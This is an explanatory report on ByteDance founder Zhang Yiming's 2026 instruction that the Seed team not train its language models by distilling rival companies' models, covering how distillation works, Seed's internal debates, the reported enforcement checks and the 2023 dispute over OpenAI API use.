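# Zhang Yiming's 2026 instruction that ByteDance's Seed team should not distill rival AI models

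## ByteDance, its Seed team and what distillation means

ByteDance is a Beijing-based internet company that operates the video apps TikTok and Douyin and builds its own AI models. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed, the company's AI research team, not to improve its models by distillation, meaning training them on the outputs of rival companies' models, even if avoiding it left ByteDance behind for a time. Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu first reported this on 5 August in The Information's *ByteDance’s Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models*, and Reuters' *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports* followed a day later.

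### The people and the team

Zhang is no longer ByteDance's chief executive. In *A Letter From Yiming* (2021), he announced that Liang Rubo, a co-founder who then ran human resources, would take over by the end of that year. Zhang wanted time for long-term strategy, and admitted that he had followed machine learning closely only until 2017 and sometimes struggled to keep up in technology meetings. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that he now spends a great deal of time on ByteDance's AI strategy from behind the scenes, according to a Chinese summary, IT之家's *消息称字节跳动发力智能体赛道，计划推出类似Meta Muse的AI助手* (2026).

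Wu Yonghui, who joined from Google DeepMind in early 2025, heads Seed. Press accounts at the time disagreed about Wu's initial role. TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025) described Wu as head of foundational research, with Zhu Wenjia still leading Seed, while Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head* reported that Wu was replacing Zhu. ByteDance told reporters only that Wu would focus on basic research and Zhu on model applications, and that both would report to Liang. By November 2026, Bloomberg was describing Wu as the leader of Seed's roughly 1,000 researchers and engineers.

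Zhu is still at Seed. 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线* (2026), a December news item, lists Zhu as head of post-training (the later stages of training, described below) for ByteDance's large models. That month Zhu explained publicly why Seed does not distill. It was the first time anyone in Seed's management had systematically explained the team's technical thinking to outsiders, according to 邓 and 张's *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (2026).

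ByteDance established Seed in 2023. On its GitHub profile, Seed lists laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States and more than 50 applications that run on its models. One of them is Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, which Bloomberg describes as the most popular AI chatbot in China. Broadly, Seed is the team and its family of models, and Doubao is the product that people use. The names overlap somewhat, since an earlier model list from Seed also calls Seed1.5 Doubao-1.5-pro. Seed also develops video, image and robotics models, but the argument over distillation concerns its language models, whose last major update, Seed 2.1, came out in June 2026.

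TikTok is a separate ByteDance business. In January 2026 The Information reported that ByteDance was about to complete the sale of TikTok's US data security arm to a joint venture. Shopifreaks' *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models* (2026) notes that ByteDance kept TikTok's commercial operations worldwide. US government decisions could therefore still hurt the company considerably. Whether that influenced Zhang is disputed.

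### Pre-training and post-training

A language model works with tokens, small units of text that may be whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and adjusts its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into a usable product. The developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. ByteDance Seed's language-model group works on both stages.

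Developers can use another model's outputs at either point. According to 邓 and 张, Zhu gave an example from post-training, saying that a few trillion tokens of distilled data quickly raise a model's capability.

### The original method: matching probabilities

Distillation is older than chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used it to compress a large network, or the average of several networks, into a small one that took less computation to serve to many users. The large network is now usually called the teacher and the small one the student.

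Hinton and colleagues started from the idea that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers contain information. An image classifier shown a picture of a BMW may give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". That ratio reflects what the network has learned about how things resemble each other, which the label "BMW" leaves out. They therefore trained the student to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities.

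The procedure begins with the raw scores, or logits, that a network computes for each option. A function called the softmax converts the score $z_i$ of option $i$ into a probability:

$$q_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, giving unlikely options more probability. Suppose that after the words "The soup is too", a teacher gives "hot" a probability of 0.7, "salty" 0.2 and "thin" 0.1. At $T = 2$, the same scores give about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

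The student then trains on a weighted sum of two losses, which Hinton and colleagues described in words and which in symbols is:

$$L = \lambda\, T^2 \Big(-\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)\Big) + (1-\lambda)\Big(-\log q_c(1)\Big)$$

The $p_i$ are the teacher's probabilities, the $q_i$ are the student's, $c$ is the correct answer, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second is the ordinary loss for predicting the correct answer, and the researchers generally got their best results when they gave it considerably less weight than the first. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments from the first term by a factor of about $T^2$, so multiplying that term by $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

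*Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) shows that at $T = 1$ the formula's two terms merge into a single target, a weighted average of the correct answer and the teacher's probabilities. If "hot" is the correct word and the two parts have equal weight, the student's targets are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.

In one of the 2015 experiments, Hinton and colleagues removed every example of the digit 3 from the data on which a student learned to read handwriting. After they corrected a single parameter that biased the student against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

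### Training on text from the teacher

The loss above requires access to the teacher's probabilities. The researchers had that, because they had trained the teachers themselves. A company that wants to learn from a competitor's chatbot often has only the text that the chatbot returns, and the form of distillation now in dispute makes do with text. A developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, collects the answers, discards the poor ones and trains its own model on the rest as if people had written them. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made up of the tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the loss is the usual one for predicting the next token:

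$$L = -\sum_t \log q(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The answers can include reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. These traces are a large part of distillation's appeal. A new model can learn an existing frontier model's reasoning steps directly instead of relying only on raw and curated data, which saves training time and computing power, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, a Chinese summary of The Information's story. Some Seed researchers argued for distilling reasoning traces, code, examples of tool use and answers to complex tasks, according to the Chinese outlet Guixingren, whose report is available in English in Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*.

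The aim of distillation has also shifted since 2015. Reuters still defines it as a way to train or improve a smaller model. *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型* (罗, 2026), a Beijing News report, instead describes it as using the outputs of a more advanced model. That fits the present dispute better, because a student model can be as large as its teacher or larger. Critics object to the use of a better model that belongs to someone else.

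The soup example shows the information a student model misses when it is trained only on text. Suppose the student initially gives each of the three words a probability of one third. At a temperature of 1, each training step changes a word's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's current probability. The table gives that difference for three possible targets.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Full distribution as target | Sampled word "hot" as target | Sampled word "salty" as target |
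|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | +0.37 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| salty | 0.20 | −0.13 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| thin | 0.10 | −0.23 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

With the full distribution, the student can learn from one example that "hot" is the most likely word and that "salty" is twice as likely as "thin". Continued training on this example alone would bring the student's probabilities to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With only the sampled word "hot", the student lowers the probabilities of "salty" and "thin" by the same amount and learns nothing about the difference between them. Continued training on that example would push the probability of "hot" towards 1. In one case out of five, the teacher's text contains "salty" instead, and training on it moves the student away from the teacher's most likely word.

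Averaged over many draws, the adjustments from sampling equal those in the full-distribution column. After ten draws, though, there is still a 35% chance that "thin" has not come up once, and after a hundred the student's estimate for "thin" would typically be off by about three percentage points. Real training text seldom repeats a context, so the student has to estimate the probabilities from similar passages.

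Text is still useful for training a student model. A long reasoning trace shows a complete route to an answer, and the student can learn that route without knowing how probable each word was. But it needs more text to learn the same thing than it would with those probabilities.

### Closed and open-weight teachers

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, often through an API, which lets software send requests and receive answers. The owner can return the answer alone or include probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, and can shorten or withhold the reasoning trace.

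The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without going through the developer. They can read the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position, which the 2015 loss requires. The student's developer can also have the student write the text and use the teacher only to supply probabilities for each next token, so that the student gets corrections on its own mistakes. An open-weight teacher can therefore provide more information per example than a closed one of the same quality, but it may still be the worse teacher overall if its abilities fall far short of the best closed models.

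The 2015 loss is also hard to apply between companies' models, because it compares teacher and student option by option, so both must choose from the same list. Language models from different companies usually divide text differently. If the teacher treats "salty" as one token and the student splits it into "sal" and "ty", the teacher's 0.2 has no exact counterpart in the student's vocabulary. The student's probability for "sal" also has to cover "salad" and "salmon", and from the next token onwards the two models are at different places in the sentence. Developers can map one vocabulary onto the other approximately, or they can train the student on the teacher's text, which the student divides in its own way. The second option loses most of the advantage of an open-weight teacher.

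### Which kinds the rules cover

Distillation from a rival is only part of what the word covers. In self-distillation, teacher and student belong to the same company, as when a laboratory uses its largest model to train a cheaper one. Guixingren's sources, as Pekingnology relays them, describe a Seed policy that depends on who owns the teacher:

| Kind of distillation | What usually restricts it | Seed's policy, according to Pekingnology |
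|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Nothing external, since the company owns both models | Allowed |
| From a rival's closed model | The provider's terms of service | Barred |
| From a rival's open-weight model | The licence, if it sets conditions | Barred |

Terms of service usually apply to closed models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, and every customer accepts them to get access. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has a licence but no service contract. Some licences permit almost any use, while others set specific limits. The same model can also come with terms of service when used through a hosted API.

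Supporters of distillation inside Seed used this difference to propose a compromise. They argued that ByteDance could run rivals' open-weight models on its own servers without needing large numbers of accounts or ways around regional blocks, and with less legal risk where the licence allowed it. According to Guixingren, Zhang refused, which makes Seed's rule stricter than providers' terms require.

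The rule is also narrower than some headlines suggest. TechNode notes that the original report did not describe a companywide ban on all distillation, and self-distillation may be important to Seed's plans. Zhu estimated that leading American laboratories pre-train on close to 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, meaning generated by a model. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026), producing 100 trillion usable synthetic tokens may require generating about 1,000 trillion, because most fail quality checks. If Seed wants synthetic data on that scale and keeps to its policy, its own models will have to generate it.

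## What insiders say Zhang told the Seed team

ByteDance has not published a transcript of the July meeting, so outsiders know Zhang's words only through employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Those employees agree on the position he took, but much of the surrounding detail, including the arguments inside Seed that led up to the meeting, comes from one Chinese outlet.

### The July all-hands

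Seed held an all-hands meeting in late July. Two employees who attended described it to The Information. According to 杨's summary of their account, other leaders first explained why the company would not use distillation to get ahead. Zhang, who had rarely spoken at Seed meetings, then said that ByteDance would not treat distillation as a shortcut to better models, even if refusing left it behind its Chinese competitors for now.

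Zhang was therefore restating an existing policy. The other leaders were already explaining it, and ByteDance had barred GPT-generated text from its training data as early as 2023. The new part was that the founder took a side, in front of everyone, in the team's long-running argument.

Reporters published two short quotations from the meeting. Zhang wanted the company to "sacrifice some short-term gains for longer-term goals", in The Information's wording, which Pekingnology reproduces. The other quotation comes from *大模型竞争白热化，张一鸣喊话：字节跳动“拒绝蒸馏”，不用别人输出换榜单排名*, a 6 August report by the state-backed news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). Zhang told the team that building models takes "long-termism and delayed gratification", in Reuters' translation, and that it should not use other people's output to gain a temporary place on the public leaderboards that rank models by score. The Paper also reported, without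 quoting him directly, that Zhang thinks distillation interferes with genuine long-term breakthroughs.

Guixingren quotes a blunter statement from Zhang, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill." It reports that he had told the Seed team this on several occasions, so the quote may not come from the July meeting.

Zhang did not explain what the longer-term goals were. Guixingren's sources say he meant developing frontier intelligence, while people close to the company told The Information that TikTok's history with the US government was a further motive. He also does not say, in any of these accounts, how long Seed might stay behind or how large the gap would have to be before he reconsidered.

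### Which reports had their own sources

Many outlets carried the story within two days, but few of them had spoken to anyone at ByteDance.

罗's report in Beijing News and The Paper's report both cite company insiders, but they do not independently confirm each other. They contain an identical line about delayed gratification and an identical longer sentence about the ban on distilling open-source models, the use of API checks and Zhang's view of breakthroughs. Two reporters who had interviewed different people would hardly have written the same sentences. Either one copied the other or someone at ByteDance gave both the same text, in which case the company may have been content to see that wording in print.

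The Paper's report also overlaps with The Information's. Both include the remark about short-term gains, the detail that Zhang seldom spoke at Seed meetings, and an internal argument that recurs whenever a strong new open-source model appears. The Chinese phrasing of these passages is very close to that of 杨's summary from the same day, so The Paper may have taken them from The Information without confirming them. The Paper added the remark about delayed gratification, the ban on distilling open-source models and the API checks.

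Guixingren's report is better corroboration. Luo Yihang, a technology journalist, based it on conversations with anonymous people familiar with ByteDance's internal deliberations. They confirmed the "short-term gains" quotation but rejected The Information's explanation of it, which suggests they were not just repeating what they had read.

*张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (吕, 2026), a Yicai report, gives more detail on enforcement. It also covers a different meeting, an all-hands on 6 August, where chief executive Liang Rubo told staff that ByteDance would keep developing its language models itself and would accept being behind in the short term.

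Most of the English-language coverage was second-hand. Reuters cited only The Paper, and Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) relied on Pekingnology for the history of the policy. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* conflated two accounts. It attributed a 2023 ban to Zhang personally and cited The Information, but according to Pekingnology's summary, the date comes from Guixingren and the model team issued the 2023 rule.

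| Report | Where its information came from | What it added about the meeting or the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, 5 August | Two employees who attended | The order of speakers and the "short-term gains" remark |
| The Paper, 6 August | Unnamed ByteDance insiders, possibly also The Information | The "delayed gratification" remark, the ban on distilling open-source models, API checks |
| Beijing News, 6 August | Unnamed insiders, with sentences identical to The Paper's | Nothing further |
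| Guixingren, 6 August | Unnamed people familiar with internal deliberations | Three earlier debates and a refused compromise |
| Yicai, 6 August | No source given for the details of enforcement | Filtering of data from open-source models |
| Reuters, 6 August | The Paper | Nothing further |
| Semafor, 6 August | Pekingnology | Nothing further |

In the December speech, which Seed published on its official account, Zhu said that ByteDance had discussed distillation internally and decided against it. The policy is therefore now on the record, but Zhang's exact words in July are still known only from anonymous sources.

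### The first debate, after DeepSeek R1

According to Guixingren, Seed held at least three major debates on distillation from 2025 onwards. *反蒸馏* (胡说成理, 2026), a commentary published later in August, warns that this history comes from a single outlet and that outsiders cannot cross-check it, although the dates fit known events. The general picture is better supported, since employees cited by The Information also described a long-running argument and Zhu has since confirmed internal discussion. Only Guixingren reports the number of debates and the content of each proposal.

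DeepSeek set off the first debate in January 2025 when it released R1, a reasoning model with strong results and a low reported training cost. Some Seed researchers thought their team was just as talented and had comparable computing power, yet Seed had no language model that reasoned as well. People in the industry were already speculating that DeepSeek had trained on text from American models, though nobody has established that it did. The rumour raised the question within Seed of why ByteDance should not use a method that might be working for a competitor.

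The researchers proposed supplementing Seed's training data with responses from leading closed American models while keeping ByteDance's own pre-training system. They expected this to improve reasoning and general performance quickly. 胡说成理 describes the aim as fixing a few weaknesses that had already appeared in the product.

ByteDance turned the proposal down. The published accounts give no reason from the time, and Pekingnology's summary does not say who refused. 胡说成理 thinks it was probably Zhang, since he was already sitting in on Seed's main technical reviews and a question this important would have gone above middle management. The commentary presents this as an inference, and it is a reasonable one, but no witness is cited.

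### The second debate, after Nvidia's Blackwell chips

The argument resumed around the end of 2025, when American labs were installing large numbers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export controls kept Chinese companies from buying. ByteDance had trained Seedance 2.0, its well-regarded video model, on large numbers of H20s, an Nvidia chip designed to comply with the controls. An H20 delivers only a fraction of the training performance of a Blackwell B200. Seed researchers saw new American models improving in reasoning, coding and science, and attributed part of the improvement to the new hardware.

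Supporters of distillation now argued that better data could make up for weaker chips. Seed would not have to use scarce computing power to try every possible approach, because a rival's outputs would show which ones had already worked. 胡说成理 frames this in terms of cost, since someone else has already paid for the computation that produced a finished piece of reasoning.

Distillation is attractive for problems that a developer's own model rarely solves. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of problem once in 200 attempts. The developer then needs 200 attempts on average to get one correct reasoning trace to train on. If a stronger model solves the same kind of problem half the time, it needs only two attempts on average. The stronger model's developer paid for that improvement during training, while whoever distills from it pays only for the two answers. Distillation does not reduce the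 cost of pre-training a larger model, for which Seed would still need the chips.

Seedance made the researchers' position more uncomfortable. ByteDance had built a leading video model under the same export controls, while its language models were barely visible on international leaderboards, so chips could not fully explain the gap. IT之家's summary of Bloomberg's November report attributes the success in video partly to ByteDance's enormous store of video data. Seed has no comparable advantage in text. This fits the supporters' claim that better data would help, but it does not show that the data had to come from a rival.

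Guixingren says that the view "if all else fails, we should distill" was gaining support inside the laboratory, and 胡说成理 describes it as close to becoming a consensus. Neither gives any numbers. 胡说成理 also names GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 among the American models whose progress alarmed the researchers, but the same article dates the release of Claude Opus 4.8 to May 2026, months after this debate, so that detail cannot be right as it stands.

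According to Pekingnology, top management again withheld approval, but its account does not single out Zhang. Guixingren's sources attribute only the last refusal, in July 2026, to him by name, although some reports say he personally blocked distillation three times.

### The third debate, after Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up much smaller than ByteDance, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. K3 was broadly comparable to the leading closed American models in coding, tool use and research tasks. Seed had more money, computing power and researchers than Moonshot, but no language model to match K3. Zhang spoke at Seed's all-hands before the end of July, at most about two weeks after K3's release.

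The researchers who favoured distillation now wanted to use frontier models' outputs systematically and on a large scale. They chose the kinds of output, such as code and reasoning traces, that they thought would most improve test scores and users' impressions. This was considerably more than the supplement some of them had proposed after R1.

Distilling closed American models could breach their owners' terms, bring public accusations and draw ByteDance further into the dispute between Washington and Beijing. Supporters of distillation therefore proposed a compromise in which Seed would distill only open-weight models, such as Moonshot's K3, on ByteDance's own servers. Moonshot would have no record of the requests because none would pass through its service. 胡说成理 writes that the plan won considerable support inside Seed and that only an engineering decision seemed to remain.

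胡说成理 also puts the legal and political risk of this compromise at close to zero, which seems too low. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models to make K3. Several researchers found the accusation technically implausible, but if American officials believed it, they could have said that anyone distilling K3 was getting Anthropic's work second-hand. It is not known whether anyone at Seed raised this point. The compromise would have removed the need for false accounts and probably the breach of contract, but ByteDance would still have been distilling a model that the US government had just publicly named.

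Zhang refused to let Seed distill either closed or open-weight models, according to Guixingren. He said the team could accept being behind for a period, but should not catch up by training on a competitor's capabilities.

It is not clear when he said this. Pekingnology's summary puts the dispute over K3 before the all-hands and lists it as one of the reasons for the meeting, so Zhang may have refused the compromise earlier, in a smaller group. 胡说成理, also citing Guixingren, says he rejected it at the all-hands. 杨's summary of what the two attendees told The Information does not mention open-weight models. The claim that Zhang personally refused the compromise therefore rests on Guixingren, but the ban on distilling open-weight models also appears in The Paper and Beijing News.

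### The rule on open-weight models and its enforcement

Guixingren reports that after the meeting, Seed introduced a more explicit internal policy that prohibits distilling open-weight models, including K3. None of the reports quotes the policy, so its exact definitions are unknown. The Paper and Beijing News report only that ByteDance strictly forbids the practice and give no start date for the ban.

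ByteDance uses technical checks on API use to enforce the rule, according to Guixingren, The Paper and Beijing News. Guixingren adds that the checks are meant to identify and trace suspected distillation. According to 吕, ByteDance detects abnormal API activity and filters data from open-source models more strictly to stop Seed's developers from privately using other companies' models to produce training data. Management may have worried about this because many of the people bound by the rule had argued against it.

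The reports do not explain how the checks work, but the two measures would cover different cases. Building a training set of a million examples from a rival's service takes about a million requests, while comparing Seed's model with a rival's might take a few thousand. ByteDance can see the difference if staff use accounts or networks it monitors. A small, carefully chosen training set would be harder to spot, because a few thousand requests would look much like an ordinary comparison.

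Checks on outside APIs would miss the case that the compromise proposed, because a researcher who downloads K3 and runs it on ByteDance's machines sends nothing to an outside service. To catch this, the company would need to monitor what its own servers are running, which none of the reports mentions, or examine the training data, as filtering does. Filtering might remove datasets known to come from other models, or passages in which a model gives its own name. It would work less well on text that someone had cleaned first.

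The rule bars Seed from distilling rivals' models but not its own. An earlier release suggests that Seed has long considered generated data useful but worth tracking. According to 胡说成理, Seed published two versions of an open-weight base model, Seed-OSS-36B, in August 2025. One was trained with synthetic instruction data and the other without, and Seed explained that such data might affect later research. 胡说成理 takes this as evidence that ByteDance is wary even of its own models' output. It is at least as good evidence that Seed was using synthetic data, as 胡说成理 accepts every leading laboratory does.

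The reported policy also does not clearly cover some uses of a rival's model. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a developer could let the student model write every answer and use a rival's model only to grade them. The student would never see the rival's text, but the grades would still push it towards answers that the rival's model scores highly. Guixingren says that Seed's researchers may not turn competitors' models into "teachers", which could include graders or could mean only models whose text or probabilities the student learns to reproduce.

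### The November all-hands

Zhang returned to the subject in the autumn, at an all-hands meeting for ByteDance's AI teams. According to IT之家's 11 November summary of Bloomberg's report, he again stressed that the company should not rely too heavily on distillation and should focus on the long term. He also said ByteDance would need until at least 2029 or 2030 to match the leading American companies.

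"Not too heavily" is weaker than the position employees described in July and, read literally, would allow some distillation. But the phrase is weak evidence that the policy has changed, because Zhang was presumably speaking Chinese, Bloomberg paraphrased him in English, and IT之家 translated the paraphrase back into Chinese.

In IT之家's summary of the same meeting, Zhang said that Seed's pre-training dataset was several orders of magnitude smaller than those of its top American rivals. Even two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, which would leave Seed with at most 2 trillion tokens if the American laboratories use close to 200 trillion, as Zhu estimated in December. But Zhu described the American datasets as only several times the size of Chinese companies'. The Paper spoke to several people about the November meeting and, as Yicai relayed its report on 12 November, wrote only that Seed's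 dataset was still smaller. Somebody who passed on Zhang's remarks probably overstated the difference, and somebody could just as easily have softened the remark on distillation.

The Paper's sources confirmed the meeting and the 2029 or 2030 forecast. Its report mentioned distillation only in recalling what Zhang had said in the summer, so the claim that he repeated the point in November depends on Bloomberg. Less than a month later, Zhu said in a speech that distillation was the easiest choice for anyone who wanted a strong model within a few months, and that ByteDance had decided against it. Zhu did not limit this to relying on distillation too heavily.

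## The 2023 rule against GPT output and the OpenAI suspension

Zhu described a decision not to distill but did not specify when ByteDance made it. Semafor and others date the policy to 2023, but that year's rule applied only to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI sold access to its GPT models through an API, and ByteDance told staff not to use GPT output in its training data. Guixingren's report brought the rule back into the news in August 2026. ByteDance had described it in December 2023, while defending itself against a report that it had used GPT to build a competing model.

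### ByteDance's version of events

In early 2023 ByteDance was just starting to explore large language models. A small group of its engineers used OpenAI's API in an experimental model that the company never intended to launch, according to its 17 December statement in the South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance says use of OpenAI technology in compliance*. ByteDance said this work stopped in April, when it introduced a protocol for complying with OpenAI's terms. Those terms prohibited customers from using GPT output to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023) also dates the safeguards to April.

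Along with the protocol, ByteDance instructed its engineers not to add GPT-generated text to the training datasets of its own models, according to the company's statement to AI Business in *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models*. It also trained the engineers in OpenAI's terms of service, according to Laura He's CNN article *TikTok parent ByteDance says it’s using OpenAI technology*.

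ByteDance then carried out another review, which the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart dates to September 2023. Data annotators label examples or write sample answers for a model to learn from, and one purpose of the review was to catch any who pasted questions into ChatGPT from a personal account. Those questions would not go through ByteDance's API access, so checks on the API would miss them. ByteDance therefore took samples in batches and measured how closely they resembled GPT's output.

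AI Business reports that the test sampled labelled data, while Pekingnology reports that it sampled the answers of ByteDance's models. Labelled data would suit the purpose better, because sampling it tests the annotators' work directly. A finished model can sound like GPT for other reasons, such as training on web pages that contain GPT's text.

Even a small sample would probably include some of the copied text. If GPT had written 1% of the labelled examples, a random sample of 300 would have a $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%, chance of containing at least one of them. Recognising them would be harder, because short labels such as "positive" or "negative" look the same whoever wrote them. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of the human-written examples would also produce about 15 false alarms in that sample, alongside at most a handful of real cases. ByteDance described the review as a precaution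 and reported no results from it.

### The Verge's report on Project Seed

On 15 December 2023, Alex Heath of the technology site The Verge reported that ByteDance was secretly using OpenAI's technology to develop a rival language model under the codename Project Seed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*, Heath had obtained internal ByteDance documents indicating that the team had relied on OpenAI's API at nearly every stage of the project, including training and evaluating the model.

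The documents also included conversations on Lark, ByteDance's internal messaging platform, in which employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence through "data desensitization". AI Business points out that the term normally refers to the legitimate practice of masking personal or commercially sensitive information. Heath quoted an anonymous person with first-hand knowledge who said the company talked about keeping everything legal but only wanted to avoid getting caught, a remark 胡说成理 cites in Chinese.

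Heath also reported that a few months earlier, around the time it released Doubao, ByteDance had ordered the team to stop using GPT-generated text at any stage of model development. That places the order in about August 2023.

OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account the same day. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix said ByteDance's use of the API had been "minimal" but that OpenAI would investigate. If it found a violation, Felix said, it would require changes or close the account.

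ByteDance conceded more in its reply than in its later statement about a small experiment. TechNode's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance's access to ChatGPT after it reportedly violates usage terms* (2023) reported that ByteDance acknowledged using GPT-generated data to "annotate the model" and said it had removed that data around the middle of 2023. 胡说成理 adds that the reply referred to the early development of Project Seed and to removing the data from the training data.

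ByteDance could remove the annotated data from its training data only if it had put it there, even though "annotate" sounds milder than "train". If GPT supplied labels or answers and a ByteDance model learned to reproduce them, that was distillation. Deleting the data affects only later training, so a model that has already learned from it keeps what it learned unless the developer retrains it from an earlier point.

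ByteDance told reporters that it had developed Doubao's model itself. This does not rule out GPT text in the training data, because a company can train its own model partly on text generated by another company's model.

### How much ByteDance used the API

Heath reported that the project's employees often reached the limit on their API access. This appears to contradict OpenAI's description of the use as minimal, but OpenAI may have been counting only the use of its own service. Felix referred only to "our API", and Heath noted in a follow-up post, The Verge's *OpenAI suspends ByteDance’s account after it used GPT* (2023), that most of ByteDance's GPT use went through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which sells access to OpenAI's models separately.

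Reaching a limit is also little evidence of total use unless the size of the limit is known. Suppose an account may process 100,000 tokens a minute. At full use it would process 144 million tokens a day, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pre-training. But post-training needs far less data. In 2023 Stanford researchers built Alpaca, an early chatbot-style model, by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. At 500 tokens each, they would total 26 million tokens, which the account could process in under four and a half hours. Use that OpenAI considered minimal could therefore still have produced a useful training set.

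ByteDance also used GPT, under a licence from Microsoft, to run products and features outside China. Those could have generated many requests, so heavy traffic does not prove that the company was distilling. Heath's claim about training depends on the internal documents far more than on the amount of traffic.

The suspension probably cut off only a small part of ByteDance's access. On 19 December, four days later, a company spokesperson told CNN that its engineers still used GPT and other outside models "to a very limited extent" for evaluation and testing. Heath had asked Microsoft whether it would suspend ByteDance too. Microsoft restated its Azure policies without commenting on the facts, according to 胡说成理, who also notes that OpenAI never published the findings of its investigation. In a statement reproduced by Machine Heart, ByteDance promised another full review within days. No published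 result shows whether ByteDance broke the terms or how much GPT-generated data it used.

### Whether staff followed the April rule

The dates come from ByteDance's statements and from Heath's reporting, and they overlap awkwardly.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Engineers use GPT in research on a small model | ByteDance |
| April | ByteDance starts checking API use and bars GPT output from training data | ByteDance |
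| Around the middle of the year | ByteDance removes GPT-generated annotation data from its training data | ByteDance |
| Around the release of Doubao | ByteDance orders the team to stop using GPT text at any stage of development | Internal documents, as The Verge reported them |
| September | ByteDance samples data for similarity to GPT's output | ByteDance |
| 15 December | The Verge publishes its report and OpenAI suspends the account | The Verge and OpenAI |

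Staff may have been slow to carry out the rule. Telling them not to add GPT text would not remove text already in a dataset, and finding it could take two or three months if nobody had labelled it by origin. This delay would reconcile the April and mid-year dates, but it would not explain why ByteDance needed another order around the time of Doubao's release.

Another possibility is that some employees evaded the rule. The Lark messages show that people on the project were willing to hide what they were doing, and the September review suggests that managers thought annotators might be using GPT without permission. But AI Business and 胡说成理 relay the messages without dates. If employees wrote them after April, they were evading ByteDance's rule as well as trying to hide a breach of OpenAI's terms. Before April, ByteDance may have had no rule of its own.

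胡说成理 writes that the April rule failed to prevent what happened later, and cites the December report as the example. But a report published in December can describe conduct from February, before the rule. Showing that the rule failed would require a message or request log dated after April.

The April rule may also have covered less than the later order. ByteDance described it as a ban on putting GPT output into training datasets, while the order in Heath's documents applied to any stage of development. A team could obey the April rule and still use GPT to grade two versions of its model and choose between them. OpenAI's terms referred to developing competing models, which is broader than training them, so obeying the April rule in full might not have satisfied OpenAI.

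Slow removal and a narrow rule together explain most of the record, even if ByteDance did not invent the April date. They do not explain why ByteDance mentioned only a small experimental model in its statement of 17 December, after admitting in an earlier reply that GPT data had helped to annotate Project Seed. If the data had stayed inside an abandoned experiment, the company would have had little reason to remove it from its training data months later. The earlier reply is more credible on this point because it was against ByteDance's interest.

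### How far back the policy goes

The April 2023 date comes from ByteDance, which gave it eight months later, while OpenAI was investigating the company. No document from April 2023 is public. Guixingren's 2026 account follows ByteDance's 2023 statement almost point by point, from the small-model research to the annotators, so it probably repeats that statement and should not count as independent evidence. *赌注十万亿* (高允毅, 2026), published by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, also gives April 2023, but it appeared a day after Guixingren's account.

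Heath's report is the best independent evidence that ByteDance had some restriction in 2023. His documents describe an order, given several months before the story broke, to stop using GPT text, so ByteDance did not make up a ban in response to bad publicity. The documents support a date of around August; April is plausible, but it depends on ByteDance's word.

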